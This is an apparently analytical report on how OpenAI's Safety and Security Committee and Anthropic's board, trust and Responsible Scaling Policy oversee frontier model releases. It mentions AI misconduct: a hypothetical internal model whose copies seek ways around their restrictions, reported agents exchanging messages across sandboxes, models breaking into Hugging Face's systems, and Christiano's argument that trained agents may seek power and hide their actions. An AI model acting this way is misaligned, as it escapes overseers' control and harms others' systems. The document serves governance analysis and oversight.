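OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical on September 1, while the old text was still in place. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an updated set of rules for model behaviour, but no new version of that text.

The committee has the power to demand precautions even without a written standard. But if it wants to refuse a Critical model, it has no agreed rule to cite, and outsiders have none to compare its decision with. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it needed them.

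### A model that passes its tests

Suppose OpenAI builds a model that stays below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, the three categories the Preparedness Framework tracks. Testers also find that the model is extraordinarily persuasive. The framework has no threshold for persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and now handles it through other policies. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release and the chief executive agrees, but the committee is worried.

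Paragraph 11 covers almost exactly this situation. The committee can demand changes to the model or hold it back, even if the model has passed its tests.

OpenAI could answer that persuasion is not a "safety and security" issue, a term the memorandum does not define. It might also point out that the memorandum deals with risks to teenagers and others in a separate paragraph, 12, which does not mention the committee. The committee would probably have the better argument, since paragraph 11 is not limited to the three tracked categories and OpenAI itself listed harmful manipulation as a serious risk in its 2026 framework.

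The memorandum doesn't specify how many members must vote for a halt, how long a halt can last, whether the committee must give reasons, or whether anyone can appeal. It also doesn't specify what happens if the other Foundation directors side with the chief executive. OpenAI has promised that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, which limits the board's usual freedom to withdraw it. But the same paragraph requires advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to that authority, which implies that changes are possible.

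A board that stripped the committee of its powers during a dispute would probably break the promise. Replacing some of the members would be less risky for the board, because the memorandum does not protect any member's seat, including the chair's. The memorandum does require that the chair not sit on the company's board, and it named Kolter as chair when the restructuring took effect.

The committee's position is weaker if it becomes worried only after the launch. The strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release, and withdrawing a model that millions of people already use is arguably stronger, so the company could claim that the committee may not order it. The committee could reply that withdrawal is another mitigation measure, or rely on the Preparedness Framework, which lets the board mandate a revised course of action.

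### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose OpenAI has a model that it doesn't plan to sell. Its engineers use thousands of copies to write code and run experiments, and some copies have started looking for ways around their restrictions.

The committee can clearly examine this, because its oversight covers development as well as deployment. It can require reports from Leadership, and it can probably order tighter monitoring or less access to company systems as mitigation measures. It is less clear whether the committee can order the company to stop using the model, because paragraph 11 refers to halting a "release", and the company isn't releasing anything here. The approval right in paragraph 9 may be more useful, since it covers company "actions" on safety and security, and giving thousands of agents access to internal systems seems to be one. But leaving a monitor switched off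 for months might not count as an action, and nobody would necessarily have asked the committee to approve it.

The Preparedness Framework covers some internal models, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of what AI can do. But its table of thresholds applies the rule on large-scale internal use only to cybersecurity. A model is rated High in self-improvement if it speeds up AI research about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. For a model at that level, the table requires only security controls. The code-writing model might therefore comply with the table even if the committee is very worried about it.

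The 2026 framework adds little because it covers internal use in only some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. This example involves that risk, but OpenAI does not specify which cases the framework covers.

OpenAI has since accepted that internal use needs more attention. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process". But these are management's safeguards, and they leave open whether the committee can shut down an internal model.

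### The unpublished documents

Three gaps in the public record make these cases hard to resolve. The September 2024 consent, which defines the committee's original powers, is not public beyond the sentence quoted in the memorandum. OpenAI has not published the approval contract either. The attorney general is entitled to a copy, but Not For Private Gain found no public information about the contract, including whether it remains in force. OpenAI has never explained how it interprets "safety and security".

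The last gap may have the largest practical effect, because the term determines which matters reach the committee. Not For Private Gain gives the example of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Supplying AI models to a military could plainly affect safety, but the company could treat the contract as an ordinary sale. The group doesn't know whether the committee reviewed the contract.

There may be good reasons to black out parts of these documents, such as security procedures that would help an attacker. It is harder to see why the definition of "safety and security" or the committee's voting rules would need to be secret.

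### Who can go to court

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has accepted that court's authority. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, but a future attorney general could give it. The memorandum doesn't require any attorney general to sue, and it lists no penalties. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep a promise, but by then the model in question might have been available for months.

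The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and its terms apply only to them, not to the company. If the company released a model against the committee's wishes, the Foundation could respond most directly, by enforcing the approval contract or replacing the company's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to act against a company they help run, and might have to remove themselves. If they did nothing, the attorney general could pursue the Foundation for failing to control the company, but that would be slower.

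The attorneys general can also rely on their general power over charities. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. Such a case would be difficult to prove, because the committee's members could answer that they read the reports and judged that release served the mission, and that would usually be enough. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require that the committee's decisions be recorded in writing when they are made, which would make such a case easier to bring or to dismiss.

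The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to examine these plans at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's terms require similar notice for all of these changes except a headquarters move.

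The committee's own powers have less protection. The Foundation must give "advance notice" of material changes to them, but the memorandum sets no number of days. If the Foundation and the company materially amend the approval contract, they must send the attorney general the amendment promptly, which could mean after they have signed it. The memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent in either case, or provide for experts at the Foundation's expense. For regular meetings with the attorney general's office, it requires members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, but this requirement does not mention the Safety and Security Committee.

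A stock market listing could test these protections, since new investors might want a simpler structure. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would remain in force after a listing.

Members of the public can't enforce any of this themselves. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office describes as "all of humanity", but the agreements give individual beneficiaries no right to demand a halt, read the approval contract or learn how the committee voted. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but the report doesn't have to mention the committee. People who think the committee has failed can complain to the attorneys general, who may or may not act, though Jennings has said "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

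## How independent is OpenAI's committee?

Directors are formally independent if they meet written criteria, such as not being employees of the company. Practical independence, which is harder to check, means having enough information, help, time and freedom from conflicting interests to disagree with management.

The committee's independence depends on whether its members work for OpenAI, what business they do with it, who can replace them, whether they also sit on the company's board, what they know about AI, what information reaches them, and how much time and staff they have. The committee does well on employment and has gained expertise, but it looks weakest on staff and time.

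### The five members

As of December 2026, the committee appears to have five members. Four have served since 2024, and Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026. The last column below comes from a list of directors' commercial ties that Not For Private Gain published shortly before Christiano joined.

| Member | Main work outside OpenAI | Votes on the company's board | Listed commercial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
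| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No, observer | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | No, observer | Joined after the list appeared |

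### Employment and business ties

None of the five works for OpenAI, but Christiano led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Former employees can own valuable stakes in the company, and the announcement of his appointment does not mention whether he has one.

The California Attorney General's memorandum contains the written test of independence and requires most of the company's directors to meet it. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, or have any "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest. The test doesn't apply to Kolter or Christiano, who aren't company directors, and the memorandum sets no separate test for committee members.

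In June 2026, OpenAI described every Foundation director except Sam Altman as independent. Three months later, Not For Private Gain listed commercial ties for six of the ten directors the Foundation then had:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
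- D'Angelo runs Quora.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, two financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

OpenAI calls Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi independent, and Vélez and Vince meet at least the employment part of the test. So the list and OpenAI's description can both be accurate. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and those details might show how the board treats a director whose company buys from OpenAI.

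Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A month's delay to an OpenAI model would probably have little effect on a large bank. But Quora's Poe gives users access to AI models, so a delay could leave it without a product it wanted to offer. Quora also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, its supplier.

D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the committee, so the committee looks less conflicted than the full board. According to Inside Philanthropy, he is also the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, which may be better evidence of his independence than meeting any definition of it. The other committee members could have ties that the critics missed. For example, Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, a start-up that tests AI models for security weaknesses, and the company isn't on the critics' list.

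### Who can replace the members

The memorandum does not specify who chooses the committee's members. Because the committee is part of the Foundation's board, that board would normally appoint and remove them.

Five of the board's eleven directors are on the committee. The other six are Altman, Taylor, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. If the board decides by simple majority, these six could replace the committee's members even if all five objected. All six also sit on the company's board, and five are on the list of commercial ties.

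Directors outside the committee have had a majority only since July 2026. Before then, the Foundation had eight directors, four of them on the committee, so the committee's members could have blocked their own removal with a tied vote. The arrival of Vélez and Vince gave those outside the committee a majority of six to four, which Christiano's appointment narrowed to six to five. There is no sign that OpenAI chose Vélez and Vince for this reason, and removing committee members during a safety dispute would also draw the attention of the attorneys general. But in a serious conflict, the committee would now need support from at least one director outside it.

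### Two boards with mostly the same people

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, with Kolter the exception. Christiano's appointment then brought the number of Foundation directors to eleven, nine of whom sat on both boards. Three of the committee's five members are company directors.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who know the company's plans can raise a safety problem months before a launch, when it is easier to fix. The rule that safety decisions must be based only on the mission also reduces the conflict.

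But company directors also deal with budgets, fundraising and product plans, where stockholders' financial interests do count. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could support a business plan that depends on a spring launch, and then have to decide as committee members whether the model is safe enough to launch on the schedule they and management had backed.

In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. It argued that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if those directors were loyal mainly to the company.

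The memorandum's remedy is annual training for anyone who sits on both boards, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Including outside lawyers is useful because the training is about being independent of the company, and the compliance officer is a company employee. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, who would probably help more than training if a dispute arose.

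Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally requested two delays, so there is now some evidence, though little detail. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in October 2025 about safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

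### The second nonprofit-only director

The agreements with the attorneys general gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. Christiano was meant to fill that role. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer at the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards, which would have disqualified him from the role.

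Whether this satisfies the rule depends on which state's text one reads. The version published by the Delaware Department of Justice requires "at least two directors", including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano clearly meets that. California's memorandum requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. (NFP is its abbreviation for the nonprofit.)

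In a document signed in October 2025, "current" most naturally means someone who was a director then. On that reading, one of the existing directors had to leave the company's board, and nobody did. OpenAI seems to have understood the rule this way too, since as late as June 2026 it promised on its website that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. More loosely, "current" could mean whoever is a director when the deadline arrives, in which case Christiano counts.

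Moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap from nine people to eight, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine. Still, he probably helps the committee more than a reshuffle would have, and Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to appoint a new director with relevant expertise.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts the requirement as met, "but just barely", about six weeks before the deadline. That seems fair under Delaware's rule. Under California's rule, OpenAI has met the purpose but arguably not the wording, though an attorney general seems very unlikely to go to court to replace Christiano with someone less experienced.

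### Paul Christiano's reasons for joining

Christiano took the job while publicly doubting that OpenAI was doing enough. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

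Christiano's argument starts with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, and he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better AI would do better research, which could improve AI further. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

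The other part of the argument is that developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which might lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano believes recent incidents show that this risk is more than theoretical. He expects that if developers built superintelligent systems without much better alignment methods, people would permanently lose control of them and most people could die.

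He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company rose to the occasion, including by slowing development where necessary. He also wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does poorly by that standard because OpenAI doesn't publish the committee's votes or reasons.

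Given these views, Christiano is unlikely to approve releases without scrutiny. If the committee approves a release that later goes badly, people will quote his statement against him. But he has only one of five votes, and the memorandum doesn't let any member stop anything alone. He could resign publicly, which would get a lot of attention, but he could do that only once.

*OpenAI Report Card* suspects that the appointment, which came soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, was a PR move. The Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Both explanations could be true, and a director appointed partly for publicity still has the same vote as any other.

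### A government adviser on the committee

Christiano's government work raises a separate conflict of interest. The Foundation's announcement listed him as a current senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department where he has worked on testing frontier models. Axios, however, described his government work in the past tense. According to a footnote to the announcement, his role at CAISI will exclude all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations.

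This deals with the most obvious problem, since he won't help the government assess a company he also oversees, or its competitors. But he may already know about competitors' models from earlier tests. The footnote covers only his work for the government, so it's unclear whether he would stay out of committee decisions in which the government has an interest, such as whether to supply models to the Pentagon.

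### Expertise and information

Christiano's arrival gives the committee a second machine learning researcher, alongside Kolter. According to OpenAI (2024), Kolter's work includes automated ways of testing how robust AI models are. Christiano helped with the early development of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide what it learns. The two should be able to tell when a safety test doesn't support the conclusion managers have drawn from it.

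Of the other members, Nakasone used to run the National Security Agency, D'Angelo was once Facebook's chief technology officer, and Seligman is a lawyer. The committee therefore has fairly good knowledge of two of the three risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. None of its members specializes in the third, biological and chemical weapons. They could ask outside experts, but they would first have to recognize that they needed help.

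Committee members have better formal access to information than they did in 2024. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman receive the company board's materials as members, and Kolter has a right to the same materials. Christiano can observe the board, although the announcement doesn't specify which documents he receives.

Board papers mostly contain what managers already know and consider important. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in different sandboxes were exchanging messages, but did not understand how significant this was. A directors' briefing is unlikely to include a warning that staff have missed. The committee would need its own people to read test logs and talk to engineers to find it.

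### Staff and time

As far as is publicly known, the committee has no staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any. The committee's members serve part-time, overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Kolter also runs a university department, and D'Angelo runs a business.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, but most of those it has announced work on grants. They include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who leads its programme on making society more resilient to AI. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

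At the Musk trial in May 2026, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't take the nonprofit's oversight role seriously. That may be too harsh, because the question was about research, and a body can oversee safety without doing research. But Taylor, the chairman of both boards, was describing the nonprofit under oath, and in the quoted answer he left out the oversight role that the attorneys general had fought to preserve. He did mention it four months later, when he said that Christiano's appointment would strengthen the board's oversight and the committee's work.

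The Foundation could fix the shortage. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's full board decides, not the committee. But staff on loan from the company would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they might soon return to, so the committee would need at least a few people whom the Foundation hired itself.

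The Foundation can afford to hire specialists for the committee. It announced in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and twenty specialists costing $1 million each would take up 2 percent of that. The agreement on support between OpenAI and the Foundation isn't public, so the company may have given the committee help that it hasn't disclosed. If so, OpenAI could easily answer this criticism by describing that help.

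### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The committee has no staff of its own, so it relies heavily on OpenAI's safety teams, which changed in the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, announced in July that he was leaving, during what PYMNTS called a larger leadership shakeup (*OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). In August, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team.

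The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for biological risks, cybersecurity and other areas to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Constantin points out that this is roughly the arrangement the newspaper had described. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

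So the disagreement is largely about whether several groups under one executive still count as a team. It matters more to the committee whether someone still assesses the separate risks together. A model that is slightly worrying in both cybersecurity and self-improvement could be very worrying overall, and specialists who each look at one area might miss this. Jain could make the combined assessment, but the committee would then depend on a single executive for it. Directors with even a small staff could ask each group directly and compare the answers.

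### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be publicly traded in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not For Private Gain cites. A listing would probably improve the committee's formal independence. Stock exchanges limit how much business an independent director's employer can do with a listed company, and securities law would require OpenAI to disclose large dealings with its directors. Outsiders might then learn, for example, how much Quora pays OpenAI. But these rules apply to the company's directors, so they wouldn't cover Kolter or Christiano in the same way.

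A public listing could well make the committee less independent in practice. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth roughly $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation. If news of a delayed model made the shares fall by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion on paper in a day, more than nine times what it planned to spend in its first full year of grants. The committee's members are supposed to ignore such losses, but that would be harder when everyone can see the share price and their colleagues on the Foundation's board have grant programmes that depend on it.

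New stockholders might also try to remove company directors they considered too cautious. Losing their seats on the company's board would not remove D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman from the Foundation's board or the committee. They would lose some information and influence, but they would no longer have to serve both boards.

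## How do Anthropic's board and trust oversee safety decisions?

Anthropic became a public company on November 19, 2026, a step OpenAI is still planning. That day, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at the company could block a dangerous release. No committee at Anthropic is known to have a veto like the one OpenAI's committee holds. Anthropic relies mainly on the choice of directors. A trust whose members own no shares elects most of the board, in the hope that these directors will take safety seriously when they oversee the company.

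### How the trust elects directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, a class of shares that has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of directors the trust could elect would grow gradually. Anthropic tied the increases to dates and to the amount of money it raised. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority in 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust can now fill four of the seven seats.

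Jay Kreps, who held one of the four board seats elected by the trust, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangements before the listing. The three remaining directors elected by the trust were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Stockholders had elected the other three directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi.

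For more than four months, the trust held a majority of the board's seats, but its appointees were not a majority of the sitting directors. If the board had split evenly between the trust's appointees and the other directors over a release, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. There is no sign that this happened.

### The trustees

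Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. The trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms, though the trust agreement is not public and could contain other rules.

In October 2026 the trust had four members and a vacancy (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. The fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move shows the remaining trustees that the company they oversee might offer them a senior job.

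The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) emphasised when Bernanke joined, so they would lose no money if a model were delayed. In this respect they look more independent than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, whose grant programmes depend on the value of OpenAI's shares. An unnamed source told the journalist Cory Weinberg that the trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings.

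Anthropic has also promised them regular briefings on model training, tests and safeguards. Before the listing, the company's certificate of incorporation also required it to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes that the notice was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

### How shareholders could change the arrangement

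The listing gave the founders a new source of power. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share. This share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not elect. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters.

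Overruling the trust seems to be one of those matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can do this together. Before the listing, the certificate contained no such override. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent, so loops guessed that the unpublished trust agreement set out how a large majority of stockholders could dissolve the trust. Stokel-Walker describes the current structure as very difficult to change because several parties have to agree.

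Giving employees a role in oversight might not protect the trust, even though many of them joined Anthropic for its attention to safety. When OpenAI's board and chief executive clashed in 2023, almost all of the company's staff sided with the chief executive.

Anthropic defends the structure mostly in its filing. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, quotes the company's view that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that provisions for replacing the special shares "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. Anthropic declined to comment further.

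Some kind of override is defensible, because five trustees who choose their own successors could also lose their way, and the public would have no recourse if nobody could remove them. The weakness is that the founders who hold the override include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust is most likely to question.

The founders' control may not last. Once most of them have left and the Class F stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

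### A release decision, step by step

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the rules that apply when the company has trained a model significantly more capable than any it has released. The version described here took effect on July 8.

Anthropic's specialists assess a model's dangers and draft a Risk Report. For each way the model could contribute to a catastrophe, they set out the test results, safeguards and remaining risk. They also have to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

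The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust only afterwards.

Directors and trustees therefore learn what the company's staff objected to, which OpenAI's framework does not guarantee its committee. But they learn it after the executives have decided, and in the ordinary process they have only a right to be informed.

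Anthropic's board and trust may not have a report on a new model before customers get it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks, but its policy does not require the board or trust to see that analysis beforehand. For a model that stays inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose much greater risks than earlier ones. The trustees might still learn about a model's risks before its release through their regular briefings, depending on when these take place.

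Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on development and deployment, reviews major contracts and interprets the rules. The wording suggests that the chief executive needs the officer's agreement, but the policy doesn't specify who can dismiss the officer or what happens if the two disagree. An officer who refused to approve an important launch would probably need the board's support to stay in the job.

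Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### The case where the trust has a veto

Anthropic's board and trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report when what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, the company might admit that its model is dangerous but argue that releasing it adds little risk because other developers already offer something similar.

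The trust can refuse its approval when the case for a release rests on an argument about competitors, so the common criticism that it can't stop a release is slightly too strong. Requiring approval here is a good choice, because commercial pressure can most easily be mistaken for concern about safety in such arguments.

The veto has two weaknesses. The policy doesn't say who decides whether the comparison plays a "major role". Presumably the executives do, and they could avoid a vote by arguing that their safeguards are good enough on their own. The board could also remove the veto by amending the policy, which requires consulting the trust but not getting its consent. The trust's best protection is its power to elect most of the directors who would have to approve the change.

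### What the 2026 revision changed

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The pause was never quite automatic, since the policy's 2025 text allowed interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level while the company prepared the required safeguards.

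Anthropic (2026) comprehensively rewrote the policy on February 24. The new version no longer promises to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

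Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures. In any other situation, it may pause but hasn't promised to.

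The rewritten policy makes oversight harder in one respect. Under the old policy, directors could ask whether the required safeguards were ready, and executives would have had difficulty explaining away a "no". Directors now have to ask whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and people can keep disagreeing about that in good faith.

But Anthropic has since given the trust more ways to test what executives tell it. An April 2026 amendment lets the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and requires that the trust approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. However, Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report, which it can send them up to a week after the board and trust receive it. A model could therefore be on sale for a month before the trustees read an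 independent opinion. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and trust consider the report.

### A board committee with unclear powers

Anthropic's board now also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. (Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic a low score for board risk committees in 2025, which may therefore be out of date.)

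The committee's authority over releases is unclear. Its name implies a safety mandate, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on release decisions.

A majority of Anthropic's directors could order Dario Amodei to hold back a model, or dismiss him. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they would have to step in on their own initiative, because Anthropic's ordinary release process doesn't require their approval.

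### Electing directors compared with a veto

If the trustees wanted to stop a launch planned for next week, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others, who would then have to give the order. This could take weeks and would probably become public. Meanwhile, the founders might ask employees to help them overrule the trust. By contrast, OpenAI's committee can, on paper, stop a launch just by withholding its approval.

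The trust is also short of technical knowledge. Anthropic's filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the current four is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stubbs is an accomplished scientist and could probably spot a weak argument in a Risk Report, and Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines, which is useful experience in deciding when a product is safe enough. Still, neither the board nor the trust has anyone equivalent to Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano. The evaluators Anthropic has started to place inside the company could help if the trustees talk to them directly.

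The trust might have more influence over a longer period. A veto applies to one decision at a time, and a committee that uses it often will get a reputation for obstruction. Directors help decide budgets, hiring and research plans, which can determine how safe a model is long before anyone writes a Risk Report. A board that consistently asked for more safety research could do more good than one that delayed a launch by two weeks.

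That only works if directors care what the trustees think. They owe their seats to the trust, but people who run large companies or have already made their fortunes may not mind losing one. Dario and Daniela Amodei have even less reason to worry, since their seats depend on the founders' votes. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq's rules usually require this committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used this exemption to give a founder more influence over governance.

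Frazier called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Choosing the members of OpenAI's committee is a similar gamble, but they at least face a specific question about each major model. Anthropic's trustees can do a poor job for years without anyone noticing, because there may be no single moment when they should have acted.

### The pretraining delay of November 2026

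Anthropic's most visible act of restraint so far does not seem to have come from any of these overseers. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly.

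The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

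*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard. The passage does not specify who made the decision or mention the board or the trust. Amodei would normally have discussed such a costly step with his directors, and the trustees may have encouraged it. But he didn't need permission from either, because the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the company free to pause whenever it chooses.

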